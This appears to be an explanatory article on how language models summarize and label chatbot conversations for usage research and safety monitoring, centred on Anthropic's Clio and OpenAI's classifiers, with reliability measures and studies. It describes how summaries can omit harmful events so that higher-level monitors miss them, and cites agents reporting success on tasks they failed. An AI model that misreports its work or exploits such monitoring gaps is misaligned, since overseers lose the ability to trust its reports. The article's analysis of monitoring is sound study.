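# How reliable are language models that summarize and label conversations for AI monitoring?

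## How language models turn conversations into monitoring data

Companies that run AI chatbots learn how people use and misuse them largely by having a language model read the conversations. A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. The model reads a stored conversation and either summarizes it in a sentence or two or picks a label for it. Other programs then group and count the results. An analyst usually sees a list of categories with a percentage beside each.

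A monitoring pipeline is the whole process that turns stored conversations into a finished list. The annotator model reads the conversations, and the observed model is the AI system whose conversations it reads. Both can belong to the same model family. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses Claude models to read people's conversations with Claude. Published statistics about AI use and some investigations of abuse rely on pipelines like this, so it matters what each step does to a conversation.

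### Why companies have models do the reading

Volume is the obvious reason to have language models read conversations, though a company could hire a team to read a sample large enough for a study of usage. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) counted about 2.6 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. Someone who read a message every five seconds for eight hours would get through 5,760, so reading every message would take more than 450,000 people. But the study worked mainly from a sample of about 1.1 million messages, which would take one person about 190 days at the same pace, although five seconds per message is unrealistically fast.

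Privacy is another reason to have models rather than people read the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced Anthropic's pipeline, notes that users share sensitive personal and business information, so protecting their privacy conflicts with finding out how they use the system. The paper also raises concerns about human reviewers' well-being, since the work is repetitive and some of the content is distressing. Models are also cheap to run. The paper estimates that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, about a twentieth of a cent each.

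### Clio, step by step

Clio is short for "Claude insights and observations". Anthropic published its design in December 2024, including most of the prompts (written instructions) that it gives the models.

A run starts with a random sample. Anthropic sometimes samples individual replies from Claude and then keeps one per conversation, which makes long conversations more likely to be selected. At other times it samples whole conversations with equal probability. A figure such as "ten percent of conversations" therefore means something slightly different under each method. Analysts can also narrow the sample by having a model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it relates to US politics.

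The annotator model then extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation such as its topic, its language, or how worrying it looks. Some facets, like the number of turns, need only a simple program. For the others, Anthropic used Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model of the time, and gave it the transcript and a question, such as what the user's overall request was. Anthropic told the model to answer in English in at most two sentences, leave out names and other proper nouns, and "assume neither good nor bad faith". It also told the model not to hesitate over harmful topics, because monitoring needs specific descriptions. For the concern facet, the model answers with a number from 1 to 5.

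The grouping and naming that follow work from these short answers. The transcript itself drops out.

A separate model then turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. The numbers work like coordinates, so summaries with similar meanings are close together. An algorithm called k-means divides these points into k groups, or clusters. It places k centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. Every conversation is assigned to exactly one cluster, even if it fits poorly. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that conversations form more of a continuum than a set of separate groups, so many of the borders between clusters are somewhat arbitrary. The number of clusters can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values of k secret because they would help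 someone with many accounts work out how much traffic to send without forming a visible cluster.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names the clusters. For each cluster, it receives 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and, for contrast, 50 from just outside it. It then writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words. The title of a cluster with 5,000 members therefore depends on the summaries of only one percent of them.

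A list of thousands of titles is too long for anyone to scan, so Clio also builds a hierarchy. The model reads the titles and descriptions of neighbouring clusters, around 40 at a time, and proposes broader categories. It merges near-duplicate categories and assigns each cluster to one parent. Anthropic instructs it to choose a parent even when several would fit. The model then rewrites each parent's title to fit the clusters assigned to it. The process repeats until the top level has a few dozen categories.

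Clio applies two filters before an analyst sees the clusters. It first discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few distinct accounts. A model then audits the remaining titles and descriptions for privacy, grading each from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio drops the ones that fail. In Anthropic's test on 5,000 conversations, the automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that such layers are not enough, and *Urania* (2025) proposes an alternative with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the output. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the privacy measures also reduce accuracy, because they deliberately remove detail, including some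 clusters worth knowing about.

### One request, followed to the top

Anthropic's worked examples come from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT models. Its makers offered people free use of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 through the website Hugging Face if they agreed to share their conversations. Ai2, the research institute that hosts the dataset's official page, gives the collection period as April 2023 to April 2024. A later release, *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, holds 4.7 million conversations. Researchers in this field often use WildChat because they can read the conversations and check a model's description against them.

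The collection is not representative of ordinary traffic, though sources describe its skew differently. Ai2 emphasizes a skew toward developers and coding questions, and adds that anonymity may encourage conversations that people would avoid on a site that requires registration. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a skew toward casual and creative use.

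One WildChat user wanted a social media caption for a reel, a short video, with the title "Why Your Local Small Business Should Be Using Video Marketing". In the summary this became a request for a caption for a reel about "the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses". Something has already moved: digital marketing also includes email and search advertising, and the user mentioned neither. Clio then placed the summary under three cluster titles, from narrowest to broadest:

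- Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics
- Create and optimize diverse social media content across platforms
- Develop digital marketing strategies and content for diverse business needs

None of these titles is exactly wrong. The narrowest mentions the caption but not the small business. The broadest mentions business again but leaves out the caption, so an analyst who looked only at that level would find a person who wanted one line of text in a category whose title begins with marketing strategies.

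### Labels that researchers choose in advance

In OpenAI's pipeline for *How People Use ChatGPT*, the researchers wrote the categories first, and the annotator model only had to choose among them. Chatterji and colleagues, who read none of the messages themselves, took one user message from each sampled conversation and used an automated tool to remove personal information. Then gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the message along with the ten before it and assigned the labels. One label recorded whether the message seemed related to paid work. Another placed it among 24 topics, such as translation or how-to advice. A third recorded whether the user was asking for information, wanted something done, or was only expressing a view or feeling. The model needed the earlier messages because a message like "10 more" means nothing alone. In the paper's example, the user who wrote this had earlier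 asked for cultural activities to do with teenagers.

One result was that 73% of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work. The total number of messages is an exact count, but the 73% is an estimate that depends on a model's judgement of each sampled message. Chatterji and colleagues note that many of their categories concern the user's intent, which they never observe directly.

Fixed categories suit counting because an analyst can apply the same list to different months and compare the shares. But the list contains only what somebody thought to put on it. Clio's open-ended clusters are meant to find uses that nobody anticipated, though two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and open-ended clusters for finding out what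 each category contains. In practice, systems mix the two designs. Clio's concern score, for instance, is a fixed scale inside an open-ended pipeline.

### Research runs and safety runs

Anthropic uses Clio for research and for safety work. Research runs produce aggregate results, and the researchers cannot open the conversations. For safety work, Anthropic drops the privacy audit and the minimum cluster sizes, because a threshold that protects small groups of users would also hide small groups of abusers. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that staff can link safety results to individual accounts and that only a small number of authorized people may see those results.

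Safety runs have caught abuse that no single conversation would reveal. Tamkin and colleagues describe a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each conversation was within the rules, but together they pointed to coordinated automated accounts, which Anthropic removed after investigating them. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the announcement of the tool, states that the company does not use its outputs for automated enforcement. That seems a sensible precaution, because a wrong label in a safety run can lead a reviewer to examine an innocent person's account or overlook a guilty one, whereas in a research run it only changes a percentage slightly. The reviewer can at least open the conversation and discover the mistake.

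### What the pipelines do in 2026

These pipelines have no settled name. Annamalai and colleagues call them "LLM-based insights systems" (LLM stands for large language model) and cite studies of education, the economy and health that used them. Anthropic renamed Clio to Anthropic Insights in August 2026, but the basic design is much the same. Claude answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation, and the system clusters the open-ended answers and tallies the multiple-choice ones.

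More recently, outside researchers have been able to choose the questions. In a 2026 pilot, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that in over half of Claude conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. METR is using Claude's guesses about how long tasks would have taken without AI to estimate how much time coding agents save.

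Questions like these require more than identifying a topic. Deciding whether a task is consequential, for example, takes judgement. Anthropic warns that the results are sensitive to the wording of the question, and that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. The outside groups first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers, but some questions that performed well there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

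### The errors and how to count them

Each step can introduce different errors. A summary can omit part of a conversation, especially if it covers several topics (as Anthropic estimates roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations do), or include something nobody wrote. An annotator model can pick the wrong label from a list of categories. Clustering can group unlike conversations or separate similar ones, and a cluster's title may then fit only a few of its conversations. At worst, the result is a hallucinated category, which the conversations under it do not support.

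The annotator model may refuse to describe harmful content, or may describe it so vaguely that the harm is no longer apparent. Another problem is annotator drift, where labels change because a company has replaced its annotator model with a newer one, even though the conversations are the same.

To measure reliability, a tester needs a reference label for each conversation, meaning the answer that counts as correct. Human readers or another model can supply the label, or the tester can invent conversations to fit known labels, an approach called synthetic ground truth. Anthropic has tested Clio against both human readers and invented conversations.

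Suppose an annotator model goes through 1,000 conversations and labels some of them "concerning", with these (invented) results:

| | Deserves the label | Does not deserve it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator assigns the label | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Annotator withholds the label | 10 | 920 | 930 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the true share of conversations that belong in the category, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The annotator labelled 70, which would put prevalence at 7%. Precision is the share of labelled conversations that belong in the category, 40 of 70, or 57%. Recall is the share of conversations in the category that the annotator labelled, 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of conversations outside the category that it labelled anyway, 30 of 950, or about 3%. Even at that rate, false positives make up more than two fifths of the labelled conversations,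 because harmless conversations outnumber concerning ones by 19 to 1.

The annotator and the reference labels agree on 960 of the 1,000 conversations. This 96% flatters the annotator, since a model that never flagged anything would agree on 95%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the annotator flagged 7% of conversations at random and 5% should have been flagged, its labels and the correct labels would both be positive in 0.35% of cases (0.07 × 0.05) and both negative in 88.35% (0.93 × 0.95). Chance agreement would therefore be 88.7%. With an observed agreement of 96%, kappa is (0.96 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The model that never flags anything has a kappa of 0.

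## What a summary of one conversation leaves out or adds

Because clustering and naming work only from the summary, an omission there is permanent and a mistake goes uncorrected.

### What the model reads and what question it answers

In Clio, a program converts each conversation into a standard format, with tags around its parts, before any model reads it. When Anthropic samples individual replies instead of whole conversations, the transcript ends at the sampled reply, so no model sees what the user did afterwards.

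For the request facet, Anthropic asks the model, "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" Anthropic also writes the start of the answer, "The user's overall request for the assistant is to", and the model finishes the sentence. This presumably keeps the summaries uniform enough to cluster. But this format treats every conversation as having one overall request, and it leaves little room to describe what the chatbot did in response. Two of the three sample answers in the instructions do mention the outcome (dishwasher advice that took several attempts to get right, and a refusal to explain how to make anthrax). But none of the summaries in the paper's six worked examples from WildChat records whether the chatbot helped.

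The summary is also short. In their cost estimate, Tamkin and colleagues assume that an average conversation has 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and its summary has 100. A long coding session can have many times more than 1,000 tokens, but its summary is still two sentences at most.

The model answers a separate question for each facet from the transcript, so the concern score can reflect something that the request summary omits. But the score is a single digit with no explanation.

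### What the model leaves out on purpose

Some omissions are deliberate, such as those required by the ban on proper nouns. Ordinary summarizers are meant to keep proper nouns. *Don't Scroll Back* (2026), a paper on summarizing dialogue as it unfolds, includes prompts with the instruction "Preserve all proper nouns, technical terms, and factual details."

The instruction to leave out names can hide that many accounts are targeting the same person. Suppose 500 accounts each ask for posts accusing the same election candidate of fraud. Without the name, the summaries describe posts about "a political candidate" and look much like summaries of 500 people's requests for posts about 500 different politicians. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the privacy measures may hide clusters about public figures and organizations. They mention lifting some other privacy measures for safety runs, but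 not this instruction, so a safety reviewer would have to open the conversations to find the name.

The model doesn't follow the instruction consistently either. Among the six published examples, one summary still contains "Minecraft", and another keeps the name of the game Jailbreak but drops Roblox, the platform it runs on. These slips are harmless, but they mean an analyst can't infer much from whether a name appears.

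### True statements and missing events

Two measures describe the quality of a summary. Faithfulness is the share of its statements that are true of the conversation. Completeness is the share of the conversation's important facts that it contains:

faithfulness = supported statements in the summary / all statements in the summary

completeness = important facts that the summary contains / all important facts in the conversation

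A summary can score perfectly on faithfulness and still leave out the one event that an analyst needed. Here is an invented conversation of 60 messages:

| Messages | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–20 | The user lists her income and bills, and the chatbot builds a monthly budget |
| 21–34 | She asks for a letter to her landlord requesting more time to pay the rent |
| 35–36 | She mentions that she is skipping insulin doses until payday, and the chatbot enters the lower pharmacy bill as a saving |
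| 37–52 | She asks for a week of cheap meals |
| 53–60 | The chatbot repairs a formula in her spreadsheet |

A model might summarize this as a request to create a monthly budget, draft a letter asking a landlord for more time, and suggest inexpensive meals. That summary is accurate, and it answers Anthropic's question well because skipping insulin was never a request. But the conversation would be placed in a cluster about household budgets, even though someone looking for chatbots that overlook medical danger would want to see it first.

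If a careful reader listed ten important facts in the conversation, this summary might contain three of them, so it would be 30% complete despite being 100% faithful. Completeness scores of this kind count every important fact equally, so a longer summary could leave out only the insulin and score 90% while being no more useful to that analyst.

The concern score might help here. A model that read the whole transcript could well give it a 4 out of 5, and the analyst would then see a high score beside a summary about budgeting, with no explanation of how the two relate.

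### How models score on a large test

In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both qualities across 28 models. They took 1,800 English conversations from existing collections, 300 each from everyday chat, media interviews, screenplays, customer service, healthcare and meetings. The conversations ranged from 128 to about 32,000 tokens. They gave each model every conversation with the instruction "Summarize the above conversation", which produced 50,400 summaries.

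The researchers measured completeness against a list of the important facts in each conversation. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, proposed the facts and then reviewed them. Those it approved went onto the final list without human review, and four of the researchers decided whether to keep the ones it rejected. The final lists contained 27,631 facts, about 15 per conversation. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, checked which of these facts each summary included. To measure faithfulness, DeepSeek-V3.2 split each summary into single statements and checked each one against the conversation.

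Average faithfulness was between 91% and 96% for every model, while completeness ranged from 42% to 82%. The gap was widest in meetings, where summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o were 97.6% faithful but 36.5% complete. On long conversations, a typical summary from many of these models was nearly all true but missed more than half of the important information, so the insulin example is plausible.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer scored higher on completeness but not on faithfulness. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 68.9% for completeness, against 59.8% for the ordinary version, and 93.9% for faithfulness, against 95.3%. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

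Zhou and colleagues also scored the human-written summaries from the original collections, which researchers have often used as the standard for judging models. These averaged 39.1% for completeness and 81.6% for faithfulness, lower than all 28 models on both measures. This doesn't show that people are bad at summarizing, because many of the human summaries are very short or follow the conventions of a particular collection, and completeness depends heavily on length. The human summaries of meetings averaged roughly 90 to 160 tokens, depending on the collection, and contained 15% of the important facts. Those of medical consultations were mostly longer and contained 82%. A Clio summary is about as long as the meeting summaries, but most chatbot conversations are much shorter than a meeting, so there is less to leave out.

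The exact figures are uncertain for two reasons. Gemini proposed every item on the lists of important facts, so the lists largely reflect its judgement of what is important. The checker also makes mistakes. On a sample of statements that people had labelled as supported or unsupported, it identified the two kinds correctly 87% of the time on average. The ranking of models changed little when Zhou and colleagues tried two other checkers, but the true level of faithfulness could be several points higher or lower than reported.

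### How individual summaries go wrong

Anthropic's staff compared Clio's summaries with the conversations and judged most of the summaries accurate. The most common failure was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some of the requests. The model tended to keep harmful requests, so if a person asks for nine recipes and then for instructions on picking a lock, the conversation may end up in a cluster about locks. A safety team would probably want that, but in a study of ordinary usage it moves a conversation mostly about cooking into a worrying category.

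Tamkin and colleagues also list missed sarcasm, misread slang, and failure to recognize a recent news event as possible errors, but they don't measure how often these happen. If a user writes "brilliant, it deleted everything" after the chatbot's code fails, a summary could describe the user as satisfied. The closest measurement comes from Zhou and colleagues' everyday chats, which include slang and typing errors. Most models had their lowest faithfulness on these chats, between 89% and 94%, even though the meetings were nearly fifty times as long. The study doesn't separate slang or sarcasm from other features of informal talk, so it can't show which of them lowered faithfulness.

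Summaries also easily lose small clues. One WildChat user pasted in a question that asked about the American colonists' grievances against England and ended with "(1 Point)". The summary described only a request to answer multiple-choice questions about the colonies. The points value suggests a graded quiz, and without it an analyst studying cheating could not tell this conversation from honest revision.

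A summary that keeps every detail can still mislead about intent, because the model has only the user's account of it. The instruction to assume neither good nor bad faith seems right for a summarizer, but under it, the summary will probably describe website testing if a user claims to be testing a website. Tamkin and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation, since a user's real purpose may differ from the stated one or be spread over several requests to different models.

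Models also add things. Another WildChat user asked for "a few concepts" that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real", and named none. In the summary, the user asked to discuss such concepts, "such as time, money, rights, beauty", and several more. The model probably took the list from the chatbot's reply and attributed it to the user. That matters little here, but it would matter a great deal if the chatbot had volunteered something dangerous and the summary presented it as the user's request.

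The best recent evidence on how often summaries invent details concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as email or a file system. When an agent runs out of room for its history, it writes a summary and continues from that. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave two small open models made-up office and coding tasks with a fixed record of which actions needed approval. On a fresh set of tasks, 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's contained a restriction that the record did not support, and 0.1% and 1.3% contained an unsupported permission. These are minimum figures, because the AI readers that confirmed the errors read only summaries that a simple program had flagged. The figures also cover only statements about permission, so the rate for invented details of every kind is probably higher.

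One of Chu's cases shows how an omission can make a summary false. A colleague approved a change, then withdrew the approval two steps later. The agent's summary included the approval but not the withdrawal, and in two of four repeat runs the agent went ahead with the change.

### Whether people agree on what counts as an error

All these rates depend on people recognizing errors, which they do less consistently than one might expect. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) studied short hotel "highlights" that a model wrote from longer descriptions. They hired 124 online workers to mark any words that were incorrect, misleading or impossible to check against the description. Two workers marked each of the 496 examples.

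The researchers measured agreement with a score called F1, which is 1 when two sets of marks coincide and 0 when they have nothing in common. When any overlap counted as a match, agreement between the two groups of workers was 0.34 on longer descriptions and 0.28 on shorter ones. When the type of error also had to match, the scores fell to about 0.20 and 0.11.

Much of the workers' marking was poor. The researchers had planted obvious errors as attention checks, including a Dubai hotel with views across the Hudson River, and only 24% of the workers passed, despite a bonus for doing so. In-house experts reviewed a sample of the marks and found that slightly over half pointed to no real error. These false alarms were a bigger problem with longer descriptions. The researchers suspect that workers marked facts as errors when they couldn't quickly find them in the text. Workers would be even more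 tempted to do this with a transcript of 30,000 tokens.

GPT-4o marked far more errors than people did and often gave nonsensical reasons, while OpenAI's o3-mini marked very few, though these were accurate. On longer descriptions, the models' marks overlapped with people's less than the two groups of people overlapped with each other. On shorter ones, GPT-4o did about as well as a second group of people, but that is a low standard because the people agreed so little.

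People agree more when the judging task is set up more carefully. In Zhou and colleagues' study, graduate students judged one short statement at a time, with the most relevant parts of the conversation highlighted. Their agreement on whether a statement was supported reached 0.63 on a version of kappa for several raters, which is much better but still leaves many disputed cases.

### Long transcripts and summaries of summaries

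The transcript of an agent at work can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, including screenshots. Anthropic faced this problem when it let Claude operate a computer's mouse and keyboard in October 2024. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's solution. A model first reduces each interaction to a few hundred tokens covering the user's intent, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the language. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern.

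The second level can reveal abuse that no single interaction would. Clicking a button on a website may be part of a test of the site or part of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. One summary can't show which it is, but several hundred from the same user might.

Anthropic's reviewers judged 96% of the first-level summaries accurate enough for deciding whether the use was harmful, and 98% complete enough. Both figures include summaries rated only "Mostly" accurate or complete. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the second-level reports are harder to check because they contain more abstract inferences. Each report cites representative interactions, and a reviewer who agrees that the report suggests a violation opens those along with a random sample of others.

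That procedure is good at catching false alarms, but it offers little protection against omissions. If the first-level summaries leave out the harmful part, the report will look innocent and nobody will investigate further. A better model at the second level can't fix this. Suppose that transcripts x and y differ in one important event, but the first model writes the same summary for both, so S(x) = S(y). Any later step G that receives only the summary can't tell the two transcripts apart, because G(S(x)) = G(S(y)).

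Summaries are less likely to miss an event entirely if it happens repeatedly. Suppose the model omits a certain kind of event 20% of the time (an invented rate). If a user does it in three separate interactions and the omissions are independent, the chance that no summary mentions it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The omissions are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same model with the same instructions will tend to overlook the same things. Even so, a click farm with hundreds of interactions is more likely to show up in the summaries than a single disastrous action.

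In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested whether summaries lose information needed for later checks. They had a fairly small model turn agents' transcripts into short factual records without telling it what would be checked. A second copy of the model then received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user hadn't mentioned, and judged from the record alone whether the agent had broken it. On 900 transcripts and eight sets of rules, a record in plain narrative form worked at least as well as rereading the transcript, and significantly better on four of the sets. A summary can therefore help, perhaps because it removes much of the distracting material.

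The records failed when a rule depended on something they had left out. In transcripts of agents operating a computer, much of the evidence was in long files and command outputs. The model rated a randomly chosen violation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent transcript 77% of the time when it read the narrative records and 90% of the time when it read the transcripts, where chance is 50%. The records also did worse on rules about what a message said, and they sometimes didn't show whether the user or the agent had acted.

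The format of the record also mattered. When the model filled in a form with seven fixed sections, it reduced ten purchases to one line and left out the amount needed to apply a spending rule. Across 611 actions, the narrative records kept the recipient, amount or file next to the action 71% of the time, compared with 30% for the forms.

Summarizing from earlier summaries loses further information. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested this with 56 small text games whose rules the players had to discover. Eight agents played in turn, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. In one version, an agent wrote its note from the previous note and its own turn. In another, it could also read the full record of all earlier turns. On the ten games where handing over lowered the score of OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol the most, the average score was 1.65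 out of 5 with notes based on notes and 3.47 with notes of the same length based on the full record. A single agent that kept its whole history scored 4.24, so writing from the record recovered about 70% of the points lost with notes based on notes. For the stronger gpt-6-astra, it recovered 82%.

When a fact was missing from one note in the ordinary chain, it appeared in the next only about 15% of the time, even though each new player had a chance to discover it. In a monitoring pipeline, the second model has no chance to rediscover what the first left out. But Anthropic's system summarizes twice rather than eight times, and it mostly has to report events, which is easier than working out hidden rules. The size of Liu's effect may therefore not carry over, but it should still help to write the higher-level summary from the original material where possible.

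An agent's transcript can also contain a false account of its work. *MCAIR* (2026) uses the term "Agent Completion Unfaithfulness" for cases where an agent fails at a task and then reports success. A summarizer that relies on the agent's closing message will repeat the false report, and a checker that looks for supporting words in the transcript will find them. To catch the error, someone has to compare the report with the agent's earlier steps. For reasons like this, Nagarajan and colleagues advise organizations to keep the original transcripts and have a person read them before any serious decision.

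## Where labelling with fixed categories goes wrong

Labelling with fixed categories avoids some of the problems that summaries cause, because the annotator model reads the user's own words instead of a paraphrase and picks a label from a list. But the result can still change a great deal depending on how much of the conversation people show the model and how they define the labels.

### How a prompted classifier works

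A prompted classifier needs only written instructions, whereas older text classifiers learned from thousands of examples that people had labelled. A program sends a language model the instructions and a piece of conversation, and the model replies with the label.

Chatterji and colleagues used five such classifiers in OpenAI's study and published most of the prompts. (The GitHub user cipherself reproduces them in *openai-classifier-prompts* (2025).) For each kind of label, the program sends gpt-5-mini the sampled message and up to ten messages before it. It truncates each message to 5,000 characters because long inputs can make a model's labels less consistent.

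Under the prompt for work, the model judges whether the last user message seems likely to relate to employment and must answer only 1 or 0. The prompt gives one example of each answer ("rewrite this HR complaint" is work, "does ice reduce pimples?" is not). The much longer topic prompt defines 24 categories in a line each, adds about five examples for most of them, and includes an instruction in capitals to name a single category and nothing else.

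The model assigns a probability to each possible label, and a setting called temperature controls how the program chooses among them. At temperature 0 it picks the most probable label, while at temperature 1 it draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. If the model gives a message a 60% chance of one label and a 40% chance of another, two runs at temperature 1 will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

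Labels can also be wrong because the model lacks information about the user. David Deming, a co-author of the study, writes on his blog forklightning that the team gave the model no information about a user's education or occupation, although this would probably have improved the labels. A teacher and a parent who both ask for ten exercises on fractions will get the same label, and it will be wrong for one of them.

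### What the researchers decide in advance

Deming explains that the team labelled individual messages rather than whole conversations because many people keep a single conversation going and jump between topics.

Shares of messages and shares of conversations can differ widely. If someone has one conversation about work with 18 messages and one about dinner with two, work makes up 90% of the messages but half of the conversations. OpenAI's main sample falls somewhere between the two measures. Chatterji and colleagues picked conversations with equal probability and took one message from each, so a 50-message conversation counts no more than a two-message one, even though the study reports its results as shares of messages. They reweighted the sample to match each day's total number of messages, but that doesn't restore the weight of long conversations.

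Labels can also be wrong because the model has too little context. It gets none of the conversation after the sampled message, and the 5,000-character limit can cut off the request itself. For example, if a user pastes in a long report and asks a question at the end, and the program keeps only the beginning, the model has to infer what the user wanted from the report alone.

Allowing only one label per message also loses information. When a conversation involves several kinds of help, the topic prompt requires the model to choose the one most relevant to the last message. If a user asks about a rash and then asks for an email to her doctor, the label depends on which message the program sampled. Across a million conversations these differences largely average out, but when one message contains two requests, one of them always goes uncounted. The study's main results don't seem to depend on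 forcing a choice, since Chatterji and colleagues got qualitatively similar results when they allowed the answer "uncertain".

The wording of the categories is harder to get right. OpenAI's topic prompt lists a question about what to do for a tenth anniversary as an example of relationships and personal reflection, and a request, in Spanish, for anniversary gift ideas as an example of creative ideation. In the published results, the first counts towards Self-Expression and the second towards Practical Guidance. Both placements are defensible, but a reader of the percentages is unlikely to guess that such similar requests are counted in different categories.

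The same wording tends to mislead different models. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a Llama model and a Gemma model on a codebook (a set of category definitions) for reports of political violence. Of 50 reports whose correct label was "other", Llama labelled 15 as assassinations and Gemma labelled nine, all of them among Llama's 15. When the researchers revised the definitions, the labels changed in the direction they had predicted. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that a label is correct, because both may have followed the same faulty definition.

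Clearer definitions can greatly improve agreement between labellers. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three people and 13 models apply identical codebooks to texts from 14 political science studies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa, uses the same scale and works for any number of labellers. For one poorly specified category, about an adversary's domestic politics, they wrote more explicit rules on what to include and exclude. Agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to that. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

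Anthropic tuned its definitions in a similar way for a study of 4.5 million Claude.ai conversations from April 2025. Its researchers labelled some WildChat conversations by hand, then revised the definitions and prompts until Claude's labels matched the human ones more than 80% of the time. The procedure is sensible, but 80% is a fairly loose target because raw agreement doesn't correct for chance.

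The layout of the category list can also affect the labels. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) cites research showing that models favour options near the top of a list and options with longer descriptions, and do worse as the number of categories grows. OpenAI's list has 24 entries, and the first is editing or critiquing user-provided text. A team could easily test for the effect of order by shuffling the list and checking whether each category's share changes.

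### A test on donated conversations

OpenAI checked its classifiers against human labels on WildChat, whose users differ from ordinary ChatGPT users. *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) provides a more direct test. The researchers paid 1,252 people on the crowdsourcing platform Clickworker to export their complete ChatGPT histories. A script on each person's device removed names and contact details before the upload. The 202,590 conversations date from December 2022 to February 2026.

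The participants do paid online tasks, two thirds are men, and many are students. The results therefore don't represent the populations of their countries, though this matters less for testing the labels.

The researchers used gpt-5-mini, as OpenAI had. It labelled each conversation's purpose as work, coursework or personal, using a prompt from Anthropic. It also labelled intent with OpenAI's three categories: Asking (seeking information or advice), Doing (requesting that ChatGPT produce something) and Expressing (neither).

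In every country, most conversations were for personal use, from 55.0% in Nigeria to 63.7% in Brazil, and asking was the most common intent. Expressing grew from a few percent of conversations to about a fifth.

To check the labels, one of the two researchers read 50 randomly chosen conversations per country and labelled them without seeing the model's answers. After dropping six as ambiguous, the researchers had 194:

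| Country | Users | Conversations | Hand-labelled | Kappa, purpose | Kappa, intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 557 | 88,958 | 47 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Nigeria | 243 | 44,114 | 49 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Brazil | 246 | 40,067 | 50 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Pakistan | 206 | 29,451 | 48 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| All four | 1,252 | 202,590 | 194 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

The model matched the researcher on 88% of conversations for purpose and 81% for intent. The kappas differ much more than these percentages because kappa corrects for chance agreement. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 58% for intent, where Asking is by far the most common label, and only about a third for purpose.

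Differences between countries are much less certain. Each country has only about 50 conversations, so its kappa for intent could easily be off by 0.25 in either direction, and the gap between Brazil and Nigeria may be partly due to chance. The scores also rest on one person's judgement, and they are slightly too high because the test left out ambiguous conversations, which the model had to label in the full collection.

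The purpose labels are mostly accurate. The main error was labelling personal conversations as work, which happened in 15 of the 194 conversations, often because the user had written in a professional style. This inflates the share of work, so the finding that most use is personal probably still holds.

### Why "Expressing" went wrong

The trouble with intent comes mainly from one label, Expressing. Its recall was 0.78 but its precision was only 0.35, so nearly two thirds of the conversations the model gave that label shouldn't have had it. The model used the label about 2.2 times as often as the researcher did (0.78 / 0.35). Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore treat their Expressing shares as upper bounds.

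One researcher found the reason by reading 100 Expressing conversations from each country. In nearly all of them, users expressed feelings but also asked for information, advice or help with a task, and the request was about what they had disclosed. For example, a user in India described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap would be acceptable there. A user in Nigeria had paid an online seller a large sum, heard nothing more, and wanted to know what to do.

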